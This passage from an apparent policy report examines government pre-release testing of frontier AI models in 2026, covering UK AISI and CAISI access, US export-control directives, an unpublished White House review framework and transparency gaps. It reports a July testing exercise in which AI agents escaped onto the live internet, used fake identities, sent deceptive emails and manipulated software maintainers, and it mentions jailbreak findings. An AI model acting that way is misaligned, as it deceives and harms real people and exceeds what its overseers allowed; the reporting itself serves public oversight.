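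The published cases are probably not typical either. A company has more reason to announce a flaw it fixed in a day than one it left open for months. The institutes seldom publish such failures, so a record made up of company announcements will make the agreements look more effective than they are.

But the agreements could also be more effective than they look. A developer that knows government experts will attack its model may strengthen the safeguards before sending it. The testers would then find fewer faults, and the company would have nothing to announce, even though the agreement had worked. Nobody outside the companies can tell how often this happens.

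### Are safeguards improving?

UK AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), based on two years of tests, comes closest to a comparison over time. The time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. The institute could still get past the safeguards of every system it tested, and their quality varied widely.

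The improvement is probably real and may be larger than it looks. The testers had two more years of practice by the end, so they could probably have broken the early safeguards faster than they did at first. However, the institute was measuring systems that it had helped to improve, so this isn't an independent study. Companies also had other reasons to strengthen their safeguards, since their models were becoming more dangerous and their own rules required better protection.

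To find out what the agreements contributed, a researcher would need to compare developers with and without one. The agreements that CAISI signed with xAI and Microsoft in May 2026 offer a chance to do this. If UK AISI released its jailbreak times for each company, a researcher could check whether xAI and Microsoft improved faster after signing than OpenAI and Anthropic did over the same months.

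## Did the agreements hold when the stakes rose in 2026?

The testing agreements survived 2026 but had little to do with the year's biggest release decisions. The US government used a legal order to take two Anthropic models out of use and got OpenAI to limit the launch of its latest model. UK AISI did not get early access to at least one major model, most likely because Anthropic was following the US government's wishes. Some British access had returned by October, after ministers raised the matter with Washington.

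### From alarm to an executive order

The Trump administration had spent a year cutting back rules on AI when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. According to The Decoder's *White House briefed Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI*, the White House changed course mainly because of the model, but also because of growing public concern and the departure of David Sacks, the president's AI adviser. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that by early May officials were considering a formal government role in vetting all new models before release. Two months earlier, the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted Anthropic by declaring it a "supply chain risk", yet the NSA was using Mythos Preview.

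The order that President Trump signed on 2 June was much milder than that plan. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets up the voluntary review of "covered" frontier models, meaning those whose hacking ability meets a secret threshold set by the NSA. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on meets the threshold, and the developer and the government together choose the "trusted partners" who will get a covered model early. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before those partners get the model, on terms that protect the company's secrets. An unsigned draft had set the period at 90 days, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

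The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) pointed out that the government can expand or narrow its review without telling the public, because the threshold is secret. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified other possible gaps. Major developers could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, or the review could be too short to find the risks.

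The order also bars officials from using its section on frontier models as the legal basis for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But a later clause preserves every power that departments have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 directive

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 was the weaker of the two, but it had briefly been the most powerful model widely available to consumers. The department relied on export controls, which restrict what technology may go to foreigners. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described this as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

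Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). It therefore shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government never published the directive. Most of what outsiders know about the reasons for it therefore comes from Anthropic and the press. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that Amazon and other companies had warned that users could jailbreak the models for malicious purposes. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position.

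The department lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. Anthropic described these partners to Fortune (2026) as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. On 30 June, 18 days after the directive, Lutnick lifted the rest, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to its customers the next day. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile and argued that it undercut global safety and governance.

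Anthropic had an agreement with CAISI throughout this period, and CAISI is part of the department that issued the directive, but the agreement gave the company no visible protection. No public account traces the directive to a CAISI test. The government did not break the agreement, since NIST never described it as limiting the department's other powers. Still, a developer that lets officials test its models early might reasonably hope to hear their concerns before a launch, and this directive came when customers were already using Fable 5.

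### The request to OpenAI

In late June, two White House offices asked but did not order OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. OpenAI agreed, and both the company and the administration considered the model "on par" with Mythos, according to Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*.

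Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff in a memo that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases and that he hoped for a wider launch a couple of weeks later. According to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, the company's executives also pointed out that the executive order's voluntary framework did not exist yet. The White House was therefore asking for more than the order provided for.

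Altman had discussed GPT-5.6 with Lutnick the day before the news came out. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had "tested and approved" the model. The word "approved" was surprising because an executive order three weeks earlier had disclaimed any licensing scheme. But fear of a second directive may not be the whole explanation, since according to the same reporting, OpenAI had been working with the administration on the launch since before Anthropic withdrew its models.

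### A framework that the public cannot read

After Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, the White House finished its framework by the deadline at the start of August but decided not to publish it. The executive order classifies the hacking tests but not the framework, and an official told Axios that unclassified documents are not necessarily ones "we are going to broadcast" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*). Prominent organizations from the left and the right then asked for the framework's release in a joint letter, which Ruberry reported in September.

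People briefed at White House meetings described some of the contents to Axios' *Scoop*:

| Subject | Reported content | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, neither of which has a clear definition | Officials have wide discretion |
| Open models | Excluded | A developer can publish a very capable open model without review under the framework |
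| Security during review | High-security storage, limits on employees' access and detailed logs | Theft is less likely, but the work is slower and more expensive |
| Reviewers | Officials from several parts of government | More expertise, but no single office is responsible |
| Version submitted | As close as possible to the public release | More accurate results, but less time to fix anything |
| Trusted partners | Unclear, including whether foreign governments can qualify | Allies cannot plan on early access |

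Leaving out open models is hard to justify on safety grounds. If a developer finds a serious flaw in a closed model after launch, it can change the model or switch it off, as Anthropic did in June. Nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, so testing it before release is even more important. The exclusion makes sense if the closed models are well ahead and the open ones can't yet do much damage, but that lead may not last. The White House may also want to help American open models compete with Chinese ones.

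### Is "voluntary" still the right word?

The government acted on several different bases in 2026, and they left developers with different amounts of choice:

| Government action | Basis | Could the developer refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's tests | Agreement | Yes |
| Review of covered frontier models | Executive order and voluntary framework | Yes |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | Request | Yes, but at some risk |
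| Suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export-control directive | No, unless a court overturned it |

The sharpest dispute is over who chooses the early customers. Anthropic gives its strongest hacking models to selected organizations through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cites CNBC's sources as saying that the government must now approve both customer lists. The White House denies that it approves releases, and Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control* quotes an official's reply that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

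The official's statement may be true in a narrow sense, since the decision to limit GPT-5.6 was legally OpenAI's own. But OpenAI agreed to the limits two weeks after the government had forced a rival's products off the market. If, for example, a limited launch would harm a developer a tenth as much as a suspension, then even without any threat from the government, complying is the better choice whenever the developer thinks that refusing has more than a 10% chance of leading to a suspension.

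By October, Anthropic was describing a government role in its programme for security professionals, which it divided into three tiers. It reviews each applicant for the least restricted tier "in collaboration with the US government", according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). That tier is for organizations that test systems such as power grids and flight software. Existing Glasswing members moved into it without new approval for the models they already used.

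"Voluntary" therefore still fairly describes routine testing, but it doesn't accurately describe how a developer releases a model with exceptional hacking abilities. After the directive, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in law.

### Mythos 5.1 and the British testers

Britain felt the effects on September 1, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to vetted American organizations. UK AISI did not receive the model beforehand, although Anthropic gave comparable American bodies access, according to a Financial Times report summarized in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. In August, the Financial Times had reported that the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of the British government, had ordered an urgent assessment of the risk of losing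 access to the newest models.

Anthropic declined to comment on Britain's omission. The week before, it had said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad as quickly as possible, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which relays the Financial Times. Some British officials suspected, without confirmation, that Washington had asked the company to leave them out.

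Anthropic might also have hesitated to give UK AISI a stronger model so soon after the institute's July exercise got out onto the live internet. Mythos 5 had taken most of the unauthorized actions in that exercise, and Anthropic had since paused some outside hacking evaluations. But an OpenAI model had misbehaved in the exercise too, and OpenAI still let UK AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September. UK AISI also wrote in a letter that, according to Anthropic, no organization outside the United States had Mythos 5.1, which fits a rule based on nationality better than a problem with one institute.

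The British government avoided criticizing Anthropic. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that the institute continued to work closely with industry partners, "including Anthropic", and pointed to the test of Astra. Anthropic doesn't seem to have wanted a lasting break. FedScoop reported that on 9 September Teresa Carlson, the company's head of public sector, said it aimed to give all its tools to the US government and the "five eye community", the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. But using a finished tool is different from testing it before release, and Carlson gave no date.

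The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was in a similar position. It began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, but by then Anthropic had already replaced that model with one ENISA could not access.

### American testing first

The suspicion that the White House had made a request became more plausible later in the month. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with UK AISI until American officials had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that a senior US official justified the request to Politico by saying that the developers were American companies and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.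 Neither company answered Kelly's questions before publication.

If that was the policy all along, it did not always shut Britain out, because UK AISI had tested Astra only weeks before. American testers may simply have finished with Astra early enough to leave the British some time. The time available to whoever goes second is

time for British testers = time between the finished model and its release − time the Americans use.

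If a developer has a finished model 30 days before launch and American officials keep it for 25, Britain has five days to test it. If they keep it for all 30, Britain has none, even though nobody has banned British testing. The framework makes such shortages more likely because it encourages developers to submit models that are nearly ready for release. UK AISI was already short of time with Astra.

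A British tester who waited for the public release and used an ordinary account would have learned almost nothing about Opus 5.5's hacking ability. Anthropic ran the model through ten simulated attacks, five times each, under the safeguards that different customers face. Under the ordinary safeguards, Anthropic's filters blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. When the model had the access Anthropic gives to approved teams that stage authorized attacks, the filters blocked none of the attempts and the model completed 34.

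Anthropic's October programme is open to government red teams, so British testers could perhaps apply for that access like any other government team. But the review may take a few weeks, and Anthropic decides who qualifies.

### Access since October

On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that UK AISI would keep testing the most powerful models before release. He said Britain had worked closely with the United States to keep that access, and the Telegraph reported that he had lobbied for it (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). Narayan said the institute was now evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

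He was "very confident" about testing the latest generation but did not promise that this would last, saying that a country that depends on foreign technology has to be realistic about how long any arrangement will hold. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* adds that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access.

It is difficult to check how much came back, partly because Britain prefers not to list what it tests. When an MP asked in January which developers had given the institute early access, the reply in Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, was that the government "does not give a running commentary" on the subject. The public record for the main models of 2026 is therefore patchy:

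| Model | Developer | Did UK AISI test it before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Anthropic | Yes |
| Mythos 5.1, 1 September | Anthropic | No |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | OpenAI | Yes |
| Opus 5.5, 22 September | Anthropic | Reportedly not; the White House asked for US testing first |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna, 22 September | OpenAI | Reportedly not, for the same reason |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | Under evaluation by 12 October |
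| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Yes |

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.2 Astra is the best evidence that Narayan's confidence was justified. Reports by TRT Haber and Engadget show that OpenAI was giving Britain early access and reduced safeguards, neither of which an ordinary customer can buy.

The position with Anthropic is less certain. Narayan's announcement covered Anthropic's models in general terms, but he named only Google's model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the successor to the model that Britain missed, would be a good test case if the company or the institute discloses who tested it and when.

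### What an agreement is worth to a country without a developer

None of the companies that control these models is British. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company is American. Anthropic's MoU with Britain does not mention access to models, so ministers had no clause to cite when Britain did not get access to Mythos 5.1. The Google DeepMind MoU does promise priority technical access, and the model Narayan could name in October was Google's. That may be a coincidence, since OpenAI also kept providing models under much weaker wording.

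Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, concluded that an institute that depends on volunteers "has no teeth", and that governments should make testing mandatory. A binding contract would have helped Britain in some situations. For example, it would have given Anthropic a good reason to decline if Washington had merely asked it to hold a model back. But Anthropic would have had to obey a directive like the one in June whatever it had signed in London, and most commercial contracts excuse a party whose own government forbids it to perform. Britain's weak position comes as much from where the developers are based as from the wording of its MoUs.

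Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute was harsher, calling any British AI strategy that relies on UK AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". In his view, Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset and could see foreign institutes with early access as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Access did return within weeks, which counts somewhat against him, but that took lobbying, and access could be withdrawn again under another administration or in response to another alarming model.

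Britain's bargaining power probably helped. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the omission of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and pointed out that UK AISI has more capacity overall than CAISI. British testers find weaknesses that American developers then fix, so the companies and the US government lose something if they shut the institute out. An MoU gives the testers and the developer a working relationship in which to use that expertise, though it does not create the expertise.

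Some politicians want Britain to depend less on American companies. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* reproduces a parliamentary debate in which one speaker predicted that restrictions on American models "will happen again" and called for a British model. The speaker said the Alan Turing Institute could train one for "millions of pounds, not billions". A British model could keep some public services running during another suspension, but the government could not use it to find out what the next Mythos can do, and a model that cheap would be unlikely to match the next Mythos.

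Japan, Australia, South Korea and Singapore have less to bargain with than Britain, because their institutes are smaller or newer, and no one has publicly promised them early access. If American officials test first and British officials test second, these governments will probably not get access to a new model until its public release.

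## Do the agreements give the public more oversight?

Officials have learned much more from the agreements than the public has. In Britain, anyone can read some of the test results, usually a few weeks after a model goes on sale. In the United States, the White House stopped the publication of results in June 2026, and in October it refused to release any of the 60 pages it had found about its review framework for new models. Australia's parliament has learned the most about how the arrangements work, mainly because a break-in led it to ask about them.

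### What officials know and what outsiders can check

An agreement between a company and a ministry gives information to the people who signed it. Everyone else depends on someone publishing it, answering a question in parliament or handing over documents. A citizen doesn't need a working jailbreak to judge whether the system is doing its job, but would need answers to some simpler questions:

| Question | What officials can find out | What outsiders can check |
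|---|---|---|
| Did a government test the model before release? | Yes | Only if the institute or the developer discloses it |
| Which version did it test, and for how long? | Yes | Rarely |
| What did the tests find? | The full results | Selected results in Britain; no new American reports from June to at least early November 2026 |
| What did the developer fix? | What the testers reported and how the developer replied | The developer's own account, if it gives one |
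| What did the developer agree to? | The full agreement | The main British and Australian texts, but no American one |

The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* contrasts this with car safety. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, shares the data with the public and sets national standards. The agency's job is easier because it can buy a car from a dealer without the manufacturer's permission. That difference explains why an AI tester has to negotiate for access, but not why the results should stay private once the model is on sale.

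### More than 40 evaluations, few reports

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but only two full reports seem to be public on American models it tested before release. They cover Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and both date from 2024. Comparing these numbers is a little unfair to CAISI, since the 40 include tests of models already on the market and it has also published work on Chinese models such as DeepSeek's. Still, CAISI has published more about the weaknesses of a Chinese developer's recent models than about those of the American models that most of the country uses.

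A similar percentage for UK AISI would be a guess, because British ministers decline to list the models that developers provide early. But the institute clearly publishes more. In 2026 it released results, mostly about hacking, on at least five named models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

It also published an embarrassing failure of its own, the July exercise in which AI agents acted against real people and organizations. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the agents used fake GitHub identities, sent deceptive emails and tried to manipulate the people who maintain real software. The institute named both models and admitted that it did not fully understand why they had moved on to real targets. Outsiders had received the emails, so the institute might not have been able to keep the failure secret forever, but it gave a much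 fuller account than it had to.

The British reports still have large gaps. They rarely give the number of days the testers had, and they do not list the models that developers declined to send. UK AISI has also withheld detailed findings on biology.

Success rates can be misleading too. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that older methods check only whether an agent finished its task, such as booking the right flight. A tester who doesn't read every step may miss a serious mistake along the way. UK AISI described Astra's steps when it reported the model's supply-chain attacks, and the description was more informative than the percentage.

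Perhaps the most important omission is a verdict on whether a model is safe to release, which the two institutes expressly declined to give in 2024. That is fair for testers who have no power over releases, but it means nobody in government has to defend a release. If the model later does harm, a minister can say the institute never called it safe, and the company can say the government tested it.

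### The American centre and the White House

CAISI's independence has weakened considerably since spring 2026, when it lost a director after four days. Collin Burns had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic equity to take the job, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. White House officials were reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. It is reasonable to worry about a former employee testing his old company's models, but Burns had already dealt with the financial conflict, and his career was public knowledge when the government hired him. Some officials thought the dispute was the real reason for his departure, the Hindustan Times reports.

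His replacement, Chris Fall, left after three months. The Commerce Department gave no details about why, Johnson reports in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*.

Meanwhile, the White House had taken control of what CAISI could publish. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was among the officials who told it to stop releasing assessments in June. White House officials had also told it to take down the announcement of its May agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

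The chain of command changed next. In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report by The Information, adds that the commerce secretary had invited both men six months earlier to co-manage the centre. In November the Associated Press wrote that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

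The Associated Press relied on two former officials who spoke anonymously, and the White House did not respond to its specific questions. But the two reports are consistent, and the earlier one cites a serving White House official. The word "informally" is worrying because it may mean there is no written order for Congress or a court to examine.

The administration has a case for the change. A White House official told The Information that coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor, and others argue that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and money. CAISI lacked influence before. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested one of Anthropic's new models days before the June directive took them offline, but that the results had little effect on the decision. Its staff may have more influence if they work near the people who make such decisions.

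A testing institute can be close to the government and still publish. UK AISI keeps publishing even though it belongs to a ministry and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the British prime minister's AI adviser. The American arrangement has a more specific problem, which is that Cairncross, who helped to stop the reports, would now supervise the people who write them. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress the centre's findings. It has kept them from the public. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding, but outsiders would have no way to tell.

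CAISI's mission contains another conflict. The Commerce Department renamed the institute in 2025 and gave it the job of representing American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Oduro (2025) pointed out in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* that the renamed institute also became industry's main point of contact, whereas the old one was supposed to work with academics and civil society too. So the same small office defends American AI companies abroad and looks for dangerous faults in their products at home. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar dual role, promoting and regulating nuclear power, until Congress split it up in the 1970s.

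The old institute also fell short on public participation. Oduro attended its first public workshop in November 2023, where NIST proposed a working group on society and technology. She asked that every working group address concerns such as bias. NIST did not adopt her suggestion, and the proposed society and technology group became a group on safety and security.

### A centre without a statute

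Much of this was possible because no law establishes the centre. The executive branch can rename it, change its mission or stop its publications without asking Congress. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, that would establish the centre in law and authorize $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032 (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)).

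Obernolte himself called the $20 million "insufficient". He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. Transformer's sources blame a House rule that limits how much a bill can authorize. Twenty million dollars would double the centre's regular budget but still leave it with about a quarter of what UK AISI has, based on the Associated Press' comparison. Obernolte also tried to remove the bill's cap on the number of "critical technical experts" the centre can hire.

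None of the committee's AI bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). He hoped to combine the pieces into one bill for a vote in December, after which the Senate would still have to act.

A statute would make the centre harder to abolish and might help it attract staff who want a stable job. It would do less for the public unless it also set rules for publication, because a president can tell even an agency with a statutory basis to withhold its findings. So the choice of agency may matter as much as its legal standing. The bill calls for a study of moving the centre out of NIST, and some legislators have discussed moving it to the energy, defence or state department. These departments have more expertise in weapons or diplomacy, but at least the energy and defence departments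 are used to secrecy.

A rival bill that two House members introduced on 10 November would go further in that direction by having the NSA test new models, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Lori Trahan, the Democrat who works with Obernolte on AI legislation, wants testing done at a civilian agency instead, where oversight "can be seen and questioned". She has the better argument on public oversight. Specialists elsewhere in government could still run classified weapons tests, as they already do.

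### When the tester's ministry is also a customer

In Britain, the main conflict of interest comes from the government buying AI rather than from politics. DSIT is responsible for UK AISI, signed the MoUs with developers, and chose Anthropic to help build the GOV.UK assistant. Anthropic's announcement presents the assistant as one of the first major results of the work since the MoU, and also describes the company's continued testing with UK AISI.

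A government customer has good reasons to want honest tests before it offers a chatbot to job seekers. Its conflict of interest gets worse after the launch, when a bad finding about Claude would also embarrass the minister who chose it.

Critics of such deals worry mostly about dependence. When DSIT signed with OpenAI in 2025, Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* argued that regulators who come to rely on a company's tools will be more inclined to favour it in policy decisions. UKAI, a British trade body, complained that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, paid too much attention to big technology companies. Kyle replied that he had met the sector 28 times in six months, or about once a week (he said about twice), and would not apologize, because "that is my job" (ITPro's *UK government strikes deal with OpenAI*).

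The government becomes more dependent on an AI developer with some products than with others. Redbox, a tool that civil servants use to summarize and draft documents, was built to let them choose between models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so the government could drop one of the three with little trouble. The GOV.UK assistant will probably be harder to switch to another model, because it guides people through official processes and remembers their earlier conversations, and its developers will have tested both functions with Claude.

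Anthropic's engineers are working alongside civil servants so that the government can eventually maintain the assistant by itself. This is a useful safeguard against dependence on Anthropic's staff, but the assistant would still need a model to run on. In June 2026, Anthropic had to switch off Fable 5. A British service that ran on that model and had no substitute ready would have stopped working, even if the government's own team could maintain the software perfectly.

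The MoUs disclaim any advantage in procurement, which is the usual reply to critics, but the disclaimer covers only who wins a contract. Engadget's argument is about whether ministers go easier on a supplier, and the evidence on this is mixed. The government avoided criticizing Anthropic when the company kept Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI in September 2026. But ministers were also trying to get the access back, and they might have been just as polite if the government had never bought anything from the company.

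However, a month earlier, when DSIT had already picked Anthropic for GOV.UK, UK AISI had publicly attributed most of the unauthorized actions in its July exercise to the company's Mythos 5. This is good evidence that the contract had not stopped the testers from publishing unfavorable findings. It is less reassuring about decisions the public cannot see, such as whether to propose a law that Anthropic would dislike.

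DSIT could answer some of these doubts by publishing how many other companies competed, who scored the bids, and whether the scorers had also worked on the MoU. The National Audit Office, which examines government spending for parliament, could check the same things because it has a legal right to see departments' files.

### Is confidentiality the price of early access?

The second reply to the critics is that developers will share unreleased models only with governments that can keep secrets. This is surely true up to a point. No company would hand over its next product if the results might appear in a newspaper before the launch. But the argument justifies some secrets much better than others:

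| Information | Reason to keep it secret | When the reason ends |
|---|---|---|
| That a new model exists | Rivals would learn the company's plans | At release |
| A working jailbreak | Attackers could use it | After a fix, if there is one |
| Detailed results on biology | They could show attackers where the model is most helpful | Perhaps never |
| Classified test questions | They could reveal weapons secrets | Perhaps never |
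| The version tested and the days of access | Almost none after launch | At release |
| Whether the developer fixed a reported fault | Attackers could exploit an open one | After the fix |

A government could therefore publish a short record for every model on the day of its release without revealing anything dangerous. The record could list the dates, the version and the subjects tested, and say how many faults testers reported and how many remain unfixed, without describing them.

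British experience suggests that developers would tolerate this. UK AISI's report on GPT-6 Astra was unflattering to OpenAI, but OpenAI still gave the institute its next major model, GPT-6.2 Astra, before release. Anthropic did withhold Mythos 5.1 a few weeks after the institute made the July incident public, but the American government's wishes are a more likely reason than the publication.

Confidentiality is a poor explanation for why the American institute stopped publishing. The institute published full reports in 2024 under the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and the order to stop came from the White House. No developer is known to have asked for it. OpenAI called for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities, and discussed with officials how to preserve the institute's power. This suggests that OpenAI did not see CAISI's publications as a serious threat, though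 a tester shouldn't have to rely on the companies it tests to defend its budget.

### What legislators and information requests have uncovered

The most revealing documents come from Australia. They are the papers on its MoU with Anthropic, released under its freedom of information law, and the messages about the Medicare break-in, which the government tabled in parliament. The parliamentary hearing after the break-in established that the companies could choose whether to tell the government about such incidents. This is probably the most useful thing any legislature has learned about the agreements, because nobody could have been sure of it from the MoU.

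British legislators have had less success. The MP who asked about early access in January 2026 was not given a list, and the public learned of the omission of Mythos 5.1 from the Financial Times rather than from a statement to parliament. The parliamentarians who criticized Google DeepMind in 2025 could not see what UK AISI knew, so they had to base their criticism on what the company had failed to publish.

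In the United States, the main attempt to get documents is a lawsuit over the unpublished federal framework. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, filed a freedom of information request on 7 August 2026 and then sued to enforce it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) announced the lawsuit in early September. Some of the suspicion is about favouritism, and *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reports allegations that the framework could serve to hide corruption. There is no public evidence that it does, but a place on the list of "trusted partners" who get powerful models early is worth a lot of money, and keeping the list secret makes the allegation hard to disprove.

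In September the group narrowed its request to the text of the framework, the terms that companies accept when they join a related cybersecurity clearinghouse, the documents that identify the trusted partners, and the legal authority for these arrangements. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none of them, even in part (Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026)). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the government refused despite a September agreement between the two sides.

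The government had to give the plaintiff an index of what it was withholding, so outsiders know that the framework governing access to the world's most powerful models is a Word document of only seven pages, dated 31 July. The government claims exemptions for it that cover classified information, information protected by another law, and privileged internal communications.

At least two of these exemptions look open to challenge, and a judge can read the withheld pages privately and order the government to release some of them. In August an official had defended the decision not to publish by saying that the government needn't broadcast every unclassified document, which suggests that the framework wasn't classified. The exemption for internal communications also seems a poor fit for a finished framework that officials had discussed with the companies. Nolan reports that only a handful of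 companies took part in those discussions, and that smaller developers fear customers will prefer models that seem to have government approval.

Even a complete win for Protect Democracy wouldn't make the testing agreements public, because the narrowed request doesn't cover CAISI's MoUs with OpenAI, Anthropic or the other developers. Someone would have to request those separately.

Members of Congress have mostly written letters. In June a bipartisan group demanded to know the legal basis for the export controls on Anthropic's models (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). On 3 August five Democratic senators asked the administration for an unclassified account of its policy on limiting access to advanced models, with a classified annex if needed (MeriTalk, *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*). They argued that an unpredictable "black-box"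 process would push customers towards Chinese models. Members of Congress also began asking in August why CAISI had stopped publishing.

The senators were in the minority, so they could not compel an answer. That may change in January 2027, when the new Congress meets and its committees will be able to subpoena the agreements themselves. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the Democratic majorities elected in November will investigate the AI companies' conduct over the past two years.

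## Would legal duties achieve more?

Legal duties would probably bring governments fuller and faster reports than the memoranda do. But most of the new laws don't give government scientists a chance to test a model before its release, which is the main benefit they get from the memoranda. The European Union's AI Act comes closest, though lawyers doubt that it covers models a company is still testing. There is also little experience with these laws. The EU's enforcement powers date from August 2026, New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and the audits that Illinois requires start in 2028.

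### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Who must take part | Access owed | What must be published | On refusal | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoUs | Nobody; companies choose to sign | Whatever the developer agrees to | Nothing | Criticism, or an end to the cooperation | Governments, for their own testers |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU | Documents, answers and, on request, the model | A summary of the training data | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; removal from the market | Developers for their tests, the EU for its own |
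| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Incident reports within 15 days | Safety framework; a report on each new model | Up to $1 million per violation | Developers, for their own compliance |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Incident reports within 72 hours; quarterly risk summaries | Safety framework; a report on each new model | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Developers, partly through assessment payments |
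| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | An independent audit report every year | Safety framework; a summary and redacted copy of the audit | A breach of state law | Presumably the developer |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed | None for the government | Nothing known | Nothing in law | The companies |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI, by their own pledge | Access inside the company, on unclear terms | Unclear | Nothing in law | Unclear |

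Dunne (2026) reads the three state laws as a coordinated set with shared definitions. New York defines a frontier developer as one that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. None of the three laws appears to give state scientists a right to test an unreleased model.

### What the European Commission has done

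The EU AI Act covers general-purpose models, such as Claude or GPT, which can do many kinds of task. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict access to them and fine their providers, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Article 92 of the Act allows the Commission to request access to a model through its programming interface, or to its source code. This is the nearest legal equivalent of the access that UK AISI and CAISI get by consent.

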